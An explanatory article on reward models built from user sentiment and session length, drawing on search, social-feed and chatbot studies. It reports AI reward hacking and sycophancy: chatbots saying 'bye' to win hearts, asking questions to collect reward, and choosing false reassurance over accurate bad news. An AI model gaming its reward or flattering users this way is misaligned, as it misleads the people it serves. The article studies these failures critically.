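# Reward Models Trained on User Sentiment and Session Length

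## How user signals become a reward, and where they can go wrong

A reward model is trained to score a chatbot's replies. Developers either train the chatbot, called the policy, to write replies that score well, or have it write several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. Most reward models learn from comparisons made by paid raters. Some learn instead from records of whether the chatbot's own users wrote back, how long they stayed, whether they sounded pleased, and whether they left a heart.

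User behaviour is easy to collect in large amounts but hard to interpret. People stay in a conversation because it is useful or because the chatbot keeps getting the answer wrong, and a count of messages doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Learning from paid comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. No formula supplies this reward for a chatbot's reply, so the developer trains a reward model to supply it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that made the method popular. Researchers at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked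 alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. In the final test, contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with a last layer that gives a single number in place of the next word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual formula. If replies A and B to the same prompt have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

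P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. If reply A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% of judges will choose A, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the model to raise the predicted chance of whichever reply the annotator chose. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

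### Why developers turn to their users

The most obvious reason to use user signals instead of paid comparisons is cost. Lambert estimates that a small contract for comparison data costs about $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. Comparisons also work best on replies from the current family of models, so a new model requires a new round. A deployed chatbot's logs don't require annotators, and the replies in them come from the chatbot itself.

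User signals also provide far more data. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app on which people talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Each partial conversation provides less information than a contractor's considered ranking, and each full conversation appears in the data many times, once for every reply. Even so, the dataset is much larger than the 33,000 prompts used for contractor rankings.

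A better argument for user signals is that they come from the people who actually use the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while real users have goals and circumstances that no guideline foresaw. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) adds that current users are the closest available sample of future users. Developers could ask users what they think, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that asking can disrupt the conversation, so developers watch what users do instead.

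The argument is strong for questions of taste but weaker for questions of fact. A contractor has instructions, time and a second reply to compare, whereas a user often asks a question because they do not know the answer, and may be pleased with a wrong one.

Irvine and colleagues write that commercial entities will often aim to optimise retention as their overall metric. Retention is the share of users who are still active a given number of days after they first used the product. For a company with that aim, a longer stay is close to being the goal itself, so a reward model that lengthens stays can work as the company intended and still serve the user badly.

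### From log to reward

The developer stores each conversation together with what the user did next, and can use that later behaviour as the training label. When the trained reward model scores a new reply, the user has not yet reacted, so the model has to predict the reaction from the conversation so far.

Next the developer picks a signal. Han and colleagues want one that is plentiful, correlates with long-term satisfaction and is easy to read as positive or negative, though they admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". Measuring thirty-day retention requires keeping the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days, as Irvine and colleagues explain, and Han and colleagues warn that such slow signals are much harder to model. Developers who care about retention therefore tend to choose a quicker signal that they expect to move with it. Lambert complains that people adopt such measures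 (time on a page, a closed tab, a repeated question) without asking how they will behave once a model has trained on them.

The developer then turns the signal into pseudo-labels, which are good or bad marks that a rule assigns to replies without an annotator. The rule may be as simple as "good if the user wrote again, bad if not". Chai used a version that marked the last reply or last few replies before the user left as bad. For tone, the developer uses a sentiment classifier, a separate model that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. The label it gives the user's next message becomes the label of the reply before it.

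With the labels in place, the developer trains a classifier. Its input is the conversation history plus one reply, and its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the label is good:

score = P(label is good | history, reply)

This classifier is the reward model. It rests on weaker evidence than a model that learns from paid comparisons. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the preference. A user usually sees only one reply, and their reaction may be caused by the reply, the subject, their mood or an outside interruption, such as their train arriving. The conversation history helps the classifier allow for some of these causes, since a user who has been cheerful for nine messages will probably be cheerful in the tenth, but it does not help with outside interruptions.

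The last step is to use the reward model's scores. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N replies and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. Irvine and colleagues normally used four candidates, and Pang and colleagues twenty. This method doesn't change the chatbot itself, whereas reinforcement learning alters it so that high-scoring replies become more probable.

A chatbot under strong pressure to score well can drift into repetition or nonsense, so developers usually charge it for drifting. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which says how far the trained chatbot's distribution of replies has moved from the original one:

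KL = average of [log P(y) − log Q(y)] over replies y from the trained chatbot

Here P(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives reply y, and Q(y) is the probability that the original would have given it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical chatbots have a divergence of zero. If the original gave a certain reply one time in twenty and the trained chatbot gives it every time, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. Training maximises the reward model's score minus a multiple of the divergence. This penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from the original but does not ensure that the changes are useful.

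### The signals in use

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user chooses to give. A signal is implicit when a developer infers a judgement from the user's behaviour. The table lists the common signals, how developers usually interpret each one, and one other thing that could cause it.

| Signal | Kind | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the next message | Implicit | A pleased user had a good reply | The news itself was good or bad |
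| Whether the user replies | Implicit | The reply held the user's interest | The reply was wrong or incomplete |
| Messages per session | Implicit | The user enjoyed the conversation | The task took longer than it should have |
| Return the next day | Implicit | The chatbot was worth coming back to | Habit, or yesterday's problem is still there |
| Retry button | Implicit | The reply was unsatisfactory | Curiosity about a second version |
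| Thumbs up or down | Explicit | The user approves or disapproves | The reply agreed or disagreed with the user |
| Heart | Explicit | The user liked the reply | A friendly way to end a chat |

Session length is how long a user keeps interacting in one sitting. Developers measure it in messages or minutes. The average number of messages per session is the mean conversation length.

Two rows are open to dispute. The retry button belongs with the implicit signals because a user presses it to get another reply, not to grade the old one. Hearts are better described as explicit, because a user who long-presses a message and picks a heart has chosen to express something. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, presumably because they arrive in the course of ordinary use.

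The user's next message also contains information that its tone mostly doesn't capture. For example, a user who repeats that they wanted only a yes or no has identified exactly what was wrong with the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such messages into a training signal without a good-or-bad label. It compares the probability the chatbot gave each word of its reply with the probability it gives the same word after reading the user's response. Words that become less probable count against the reply. It is unclear whether the extra content helps. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative, the model improved on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

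### What counts as helpful

Ouyang and colleagues call a model helpful if it helps the user solve their task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants them to be "genuinely helpful", which it explains as benefiting the users and operators (the businesses that build on the models) they interact with. The two definitions are equivalent for a request to repair a spreadsheet formula, but they differ when completing the task doesn't benefit the user.

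Suppose a student asks a chatbot at midnight to write an essay, takes the essay, says thank you and returns the next night. These actions are easy to record, but they may not match what the student would say on reflection. A month later, the student may wish the chatbot had helped them write their own essay. Whether the chatbot served the student well is a separate question about their learning and prospects, and they could be wrong about it even after a month's thought.

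A reply is best judged helpful to the extent that it does what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought it over. The definition of an error below uses "what users want" in this sense. This standard has a practical advantage, because researchers can partly measure it by asking users later or by telling them what they did not know. A developer who aims instead at what serves the user, against the user's own considered view, takes on a much more paternal role. No one can read helpfulness in this sense directly from a log, however. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which concerns fitting a language model to individual users, states formally that satisfaction exists in the user's judgement, that no algorithm can observe it directly, and that behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. Its method therefore has to assume that users' corrections are, on average, attempts to get a reply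 they will like better.

### Two errors

Suppose that r is the reward model's score for a reply, s is the rate at which users would really give the signal after it, and h is how helpful the reply is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

r − h = (r − s) + (s − h)

Reward model error, r − s, is the gap between the reward model's score r and the signal s that users actually give. Signal error, s − h, is the gap between that signal and what users want, h. If the reward model predicts that users will leave after a reply and they stay, the mistake is reward model error. It is signal error if the model correctly predicts that they will stay, but they stay because the reply misled them.

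More data reduces only reward model error. Imagine a question with two possible answers, one correct and dull, the other flattering and false. Forty per cent of users respond warmly to the correct answer and 60% to the false one. A thousand logged conversations for each answer would pin those rates down to within about three percentage points, and a million would pin them down to within a tenth of a point. The ranking stays upside down throughout. All the extra conversations have done is make the reward model surer of it. (Even reward model error shrinks only for replies of the kind the log contains. A chatbot in training soon writes replies of other kinds, and predictions about those can be poor.)

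Silence is one source of signal error that researchers have tried to repair. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, take the example of copying a reply to the clipboard. They write the observed signal as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on liking it, and Y is 1 if the user copies it. A copy therefore means that the user liked the reply. No copy might mean that the user disliked it, or that they liked it but had no reason to copy it. People copy good factual answers but rarely copy good conversation, so a developer who treats every uncopied reply as bad will train the reward model to treat conversation as bad. Wang and colleagues estimate liking and disposition separately, and prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are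 correct. They tested the method on public datasets with known labels and simulated which users would act, so its performance when real users give no signal is still unknown. The equation also assumes that a user who disliked the reply never produces a signal, which is reasonable for copying but false for session length, because annoyance can prolong a session as readily as pleasure.

Signal error matters more once a developer optimises for the signal. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control. Among ordinary chatbot replies, longer conversations may well go with better ones. But a chatbot trained to lengthen conversations will also learn ways of doing so that don't improve its replies, and the correlation will no longer hold.

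Over-optimisation occurs when a developer optimises a chatbot so far that its score keeps rising while its helpfulness levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot does improve at what the reward model measures, but in his words, "the metric itself was never quite right".

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Either error can lead to it. Lambert mentions chatbots that repeat rare words that a reward model happens to score highly, although no annotator shares that preference. Meta's chatbot said "bye" more often after it was trained to attract hearts, because the reward model had correctly learned that users like to leave a heart on a farewell.

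### Three users

In this invented example, a reply is labeled good on length if the user sends at least three more messages, and good on sentiment if the user's next message is positive. User A asks a question, gets a correct answer, writes "thanks" and leaves. User B gets a wrong answer and argues with the chatbot for ten messages. User C asks about a test result, gets accurate bad news, writes one sad message and leaves.

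| User | Reply | Helpful? | Length label | Sentiment label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct answer | Yes | Bad: wrong | Good: right |
| B | Wrong answer | No | Good: wrong | Bad: right |
| C | Accurate bad news | Yes | Bad: wrong | Bad: wrong |

The length label is wrong for all three replies. Even a reward model that predicted it perfectly would score the reply to user B above the other two. The cut-off matters too. If one further message were enough, all three replies would count as good and a reward model would learn nothing from the label. The sentiment label can also go wrong over such details. Pang and colleagues counted the next message as positive only if it had at least five words, and under that rule the correct answer to user A would be labeled bad because "thanks" is too short.

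The sentiment label is right for two of the three conversations in the table, and it might do much better on real traffic. If conversations like C's make up 5% of traffic and the label is right in all the others, it agrees with helpfulness 95% of the time. With best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts several replies to C's question and sends the one the reward model scores highest. One draft gives the bad news, and another says, falsely, that there is probably nothing to worry about. People respond more warmly to reassurance than to bad news, so the reward model scores the false reply higher and C receives it. The same thing happens to the next user in C's position. This rewards sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and the 95% agreement rate does not reveal the problem.

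Combining session length and sentiment does not solve the problem with user C. Suppose a user D gets a rude and useless reply, sends one curt complaint and leaves. C got a helpful reply, but both conversations are labeled bad on length and sentiment. No rule based only on these two labels can tell them apart, however many conversations the developer logs. Doing so requires other information, such as a fact-check of the reply or a follow-up question to the user some time later.

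## Session length in search engines and social feeds

Search and social media companies counted queries, clicks and minutes of use long before anyone trained a chatbot on such numbers. Their engineers learned, partly by accident, that people sometimes use a product more when it gets worse.

### The Bing bug

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, evaluates changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. In one test described in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a bug gave one group very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. The broken version therefore looked better when judged by two of the executives' main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

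When Bing showed bad results, people searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked more relevant beside the bad results. Bing had counted the queries correctly, so this was purely a signal error.

Kohavi and colleagues resolved the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

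A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure a change in the number of users, because the experimenter decides how many users each group gets. Sessions per user should rise when search improves, since satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should fall, since people need fewer attempts, but a fall is a good sign only if people finish what they came to do, because someone who gives up after one query also has a short session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count queries per task, but tasks are hard to identify in a log.

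Suppose 1,000 users each start ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the users then get fed up and start only nine sessions a month, it falls to 19,800. The rise in queries per session appears within days, but the drop in sessions may take months, so a team relying on a short test can approve a change that loses users in the end. Bing's team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. The team still had to assume that a better experience would eventually bring in more users, which no controlled experiment of this kind could confirm.

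### Leaving early and staying long

Search engineers used to regard a query without a click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that someone who searches for the weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave, and called this good abandonment. To estimate how common it could be, the three Google researchers sampled 3,600 queries from phones and PCs in the United States, China and Japan. After each query, the user had neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. The researchers judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query without a click.

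| Country | Phone: possibly answerable | PC: possibly answerable |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds. When the researchers looked at Google's results pages, they thought the page had clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries. They could not ask the searchers. One person searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York and got a page without the answer. In the log, that person's departure looks the same as the departure of someone who read the weather forecast and left satisfied.

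Time spent on a page is similarly ambiguous. Dwell time is how long a searcher stays on a page after clicking a result, and a common rule counted a click as satisfying if the searcher stayed at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two counterexamples from a commercial search engine. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and human judges rated the click unsatisfying. Another spent 19 seconds finding out what to serve with chicken parmesan, and the judges rated that click satisfying.

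Kim and colleagues then trained classifiers on 3,204 clicks, half of which the judges had rated as satisfying. A classifier using dwell time alone was right 56.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One that ignored dwell time and used features of the query and the page, such as topic and reading level, reached 73.7%. Adding the raw number of seconds raised this only to 74.2%, while instead adding features built from the typical dwell times of satisfying and unsatisfying clicks on similar pages raised it to about 81%. Dwell time is therefore informative, but using a single cut-off for every page loses most of that information. The judges were outsiders reading a log, so these figures measure agreement with their opinions rather than with the searchers' own.

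### The Twitter audit

People usually search to complete a task, which gives an engineer some reason to think that a shorter session is better. They often open a social feed with no task in mind, and the obvious check there is to ask them whether they want what the feed shows them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter, now X, whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see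 tweets like it.

Readers rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and its selection left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

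The gap in usage is far larger. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than others. The two studies measured different people at different times, but given both numbers, it is hard to treat the extra use as a measure of how much more people wanted the tweets.

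Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences. It contained less anger and partisanship. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be calmer and more one-sided. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

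### When more time means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how the amount people use something can differ from how much they value it. Its first example is a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the guest had eaten nearly all the salad instead, the host would probably be right to conclude that the guest loves it.

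In the model, a platform wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
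- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is interested and gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. That takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases gives

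session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective side decides not to visit, and both quantities are zero. The table shows this calculation for invented feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
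| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds have the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell which of them it has built. If it keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to ten items, at which point the user gains nothing from visiting. If it raises p slightly more, the user quits "cold turkey", with no earlier decline in the data.

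Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best content available, it must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, and Bing's bad results had much the same effect. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item, maximising session length comes close to maximising value. If the more moreish videos are also better, value may rise with session length for a while before it falls.

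In the model, return visits, which Bing's remedy relies on, are better evidence of value than long sessions because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. But a visit shows only that the user expects some net value, and users of the second feed keep visiting even though they get a fifth of the value they used to. Real users have different alternatives, so some would leave earlier than others, and a platform would probably get some warning. The model also assumes that people correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them, but habit could keep them coming back after visits stop being worthwhile.

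### What engagement reveals and what surveys add

Engagement can still be a useful measure. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than chronological ranking, with differences that last for months or years. In experiments in 2020, largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. If engagement ranking mostly exhausted people, they would probably leave eventually. Measuring engagement over a longer period can also improve on a shorter-term measure. When YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time in 2012, it reported fewer clicks at first but higher retention in the long run.

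The comparison with chronological feeds doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, though, because the platforms' normal rankings also include quality scores, which demote items such as clickbait for every viewer. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these scores. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which would have been too short to show either long-term effect.

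Surveys are a more direct remedy, but they yield few answers, so platforms train a model to predict how users would answer, much as a reward model predicts a signal. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of survey questions matters a great deal, and most ranking changes affect general satisfaction or wellbeing too little for an experiment to detect. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improved retention.

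Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the good matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey model takes Meta's existing predictions of user behaviour as inputs, so the engagement data evidently contained much information about people's interests that the old rules did not capture.

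In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like a given post. They compared the answers with those to two other surveys, using about 199,000 responses from 18 countries. A model given a user's past behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth the user's time did not improve accuracy, and asking whether it matched their interests barely did. When the team used predicted answers to the new question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%.

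The "worth your time" question is the closest of the three to what users want, but it did not help predict who came back. This counts against treating retention as a stand-in for value. Bakhshi and colleagues have found a better way to predict return visits, and the drop in complaints suggests that users benefited too, but a survey chosen because it predicts retention shares any flaws retention has as a measure of value.

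### From ranking to writing

The Bing lesson applies directly to chatbots that people use for tasks, where a fall in messages per session is a good sign if users are getting their tasks done. Good abandonment matters even more for these chatbots than for search engines, because a search engine mostly provides links to answers, while a chatbot's reply is supposed to be the answer, and it is normal for users to leave without responding to a good one. The lesson applies less well to companion apps such as Chai, where users may come for the conversation itself and a social feed is the closer comparison.

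Context helped Kim and colleagues interpret dwell time because they had human judgements of satisfaction to train on. A reward model trained on session length also has context, because it reads the whole conversation, and it can learn that some subjects take longer than others. But it has no such judgements to learn from, so context reduces only reward model error.

The largest difference is that a ranker chooses among existing items, while a chatbot writes its own. A feed can promote the most compulsive video anyone has uploaded, and creators will make more like it over time, but the ranker can't produce one itself. A chatbot under reinforcement learning can learn to hold back half an answer, end every message with a question or flatter one particular user, even if its earlier replies did none of these things. Best-of-N selection lies in between, since it only picks among the model's drafts.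 The reassuring theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that none of the available content is very moreish. A platform can at least inspect its videos to check this, but the range of replies a chatbot might write changes during training.

Chatbot developers also lack some of the safeguards that social feeds have. Thousands of people may see the same post, so a platform can check whether it appeals to many different kinds of viewer, which Cunningham and colleagues report is often a sign of quality. Most chatbot replies have only one reader, so developers cannot make the same check. However, a chatbot user who wants a shorter reply can ask for one, and the request goes into the log, whereas on most platforms only a few per cent of users ever use the controls that change what their feed contains.

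## Rewarding positive user sentiment in the MIT dialogue experiments

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran early tests of whether a chatbot could improve by learning which of its replies put users in a good mood. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a log of conversations. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with about three times as much data. Their chatbots had about 77 million parameters and could write at most about 30 words at a time. The baseline chatbot scored 2.65 out of 7 for quality, so these results are weak evidence of how well a modern chatbot would do. They are still useful because the researchers trained a separate chatbot on each of several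 signals and had people talk to all of the chatbots.

### Earlier work on tone

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict from a user's message whether the user was satisfied. Crowdworkers provided the labels by rating each reply from 1 to 5 as they chatted. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.84 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 40,000. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) When the classifier detected that a user was dissatisfied, the chatbot asked what it should have said.

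Excellent replies were much harder to detect. When the researchers tried to pick out replies rated 5, at most 70% of their picks were right, even when they aimed to find only a tenth of such replies. Annoyed users tend to complain in one of a few ways, such as asking what the chatbot is talking about, while happy users mostly carry on with the conversation. Adding the chatbot's own well-received replies to its training data also reduced how often it chose the right reply out of 20 candidates, from 30.3% to 22.7%. This is a problem for rewarding positive sentiment, because tone seems to be a better sign of bad replies than of good ones.

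In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a reward model that predicted the user's tone in advance. The sentiment classifier that supplied its labels was about 91% accurate on its own test data. The reward model matched those labels only about 71% of the time, which suggests that a user's tone is harder to predict in advance than to recognise.

Shin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one chatbot on the user's predicted sentiment and another on the positivity of its own replies. When someone described freezing before a roller coaster ride, the chatbot rewarded for its own positivity replied that it sounded like a lot of fun, while the other guessed that the person had been scared. Crowdworkers who read 50 sample dialogues rated the chatbot trained on user sentiment 3.33 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.18 for the one trained on its own positivity and 3.01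 for one with no reward. The crowdworkers didn't talk to the chatbots, so the study doesn't show whether real users' moods improved.

### The MIT design

The MIT group put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and logged people's conversations with them. The 2020 log contained 46,061 pairs of a user message and a chatbot reply, and 45,179 remained after the researchers removed profanity and invalid messages. Users could vote individual replies up or down.

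To score sentiment, the researchers used DeepMoji, a model trained on Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis goes with a text. They gave each emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, and added up the results:

sentiment = sum over emojis of (weight × predicted probability)

If DeepMoji assigned a probability of 70% to a smile (weight 1) and 30% to a frown (weight −1), the message would score 0.4.

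Jaques and colleagues used the score of the user's actual next message as the reward for the reply before it, rather than training a separate reward model. The chatbot's own network learned to estimate how much reward would follow each word it might write. They trained only on the existing log of conversations so that they could check each chatbot before the public used it. Then 80 crowdworkers talked to the chatbots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Each chatbot received 40 sets of ratings.

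### Why a fixed log misleads the chatbot

The standard method, called Q-learning, estimates the value of each possible next word as

value = reward now + γ × (highest estimated value among the words that could follow)

where γ, here 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. The trouble comes from taking the highest estimate. The chatbot had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and in any given conversation the log shows what happened after only a few of them. The network has to guess the value of the rest. Some guesses are too high and others too low, and the highest guess is usually one that is too high.

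The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the words are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of eight estimates will exceed the true value by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 20,000 by about 4. Jaques and colleagues give eight as a typical number of actions in a video game, where researchers had mostly used such methods. The formula also uses each overestimate to calculate the value of the word before it, so errors build up along the sentence.

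If a chatbot overrates a reply while it is still talking to people, it can try the reply, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. A chatbot trained on a fixed log never gets that reaction, so training pushes it towards replies that the log has little data about.

One chatbot trained this way asked a question in every message, such as "where did you say to me?", and always wrote the maximum number of words. The reward included half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark, so the constant questions were reward hacking. The chatbot had estimated that part of the reward correctly. The garbled wording was a separate problem, which would be expected if the chatbot overestimated the value of phrases that did not appear in the log.

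### How the KL penalty helps

The researchers' main remedy was a KL penalty, which kept the chatbot close to the original language model, trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Training maximised half the average reward, minus the KL divergence. For a single choice between replies, the solution has a simple form. If Q(y) is the probability that the original gives reply y, the trained chatbot's probability P(y) is proportional to

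Q(y) × e^(estimated reward / 2)

A high estimate therefore multiplies a reply's original probability, so a reply that was extremely unlikely usually stays unlikely. Suppose the original model gives a sensible reply one time in ten and a garbled one one time in a million, and the true reward for both is zero. If the network overestimates the garbled reply by 10 points, its probability rises about 150-fold, to roughly one in 7,000. The overestimate would have to reach 23 points for the garbled reply to become as likely as the sensible one.

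The two penalised chatbots in the 2020 study scored much higher for quality than the unpenalised one (2.23 and 1.98, against 1.30), and their advantage in total ratings was statistically significant.

But the penalty only discourages implausible language. Polite and cheerful sentences are plausible, so a chatbot can produce far more of them with little penalty. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues noticed that all the chatbots they had trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. When a user asked one of the 2020 chatbots what was up, it wished them a great day and all the best. The penalty reduces reward model error by keeping the chatbot close to language whose reward it can estimate, but it doesn't reduce signal error. If users respond warmly to empty pleasantries, the chatbot's high reward estimate for them is correct.

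### Which signals matched upvotes

Before choosing rewards for the 2020 study, the researchers computed about 30 measures for each reply and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted up. The measures that were higher included users' sentiment and laughter (counted from strings such as "ha" and "lol"), the chatbot's own sentiment, a lack of repetition, and similarity between the reply and the user's message.

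Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies. This is some evidence against using session length as a reward, though the researchers had to divide each conversation's length among its replies, and they did so in a way that favours the last few. For reply n in a conversation of N turns, the formula was

length reward = N × γ^(N − n)

With the discount factor γ at 0.5, the ninth reply in a ten-turn conversation gets 5 points and the fifth gets about 0.3, so an excellent early reply that kept someone talking would have received almost nothing. A chatbot trained on this measure in 2019 scored 2.20 for quality, about the same as one trained on votes.

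### What users thought of the chatbots

The table gives the main comparison from 2020. Human reward is a score that combines signs of a positive user reaction, such as sentiment and laughter. Votes and human reward are standardised so that zero is average, and the ranges for quality are 95% confidence intervals.

| Chatbot | Quality | Diversity | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, not trained on reactions | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
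| KL penalty, standard Q-learning | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, softened maximum | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Best of several words drawn from the original | 1.80 ± 0.41 | 3.22 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
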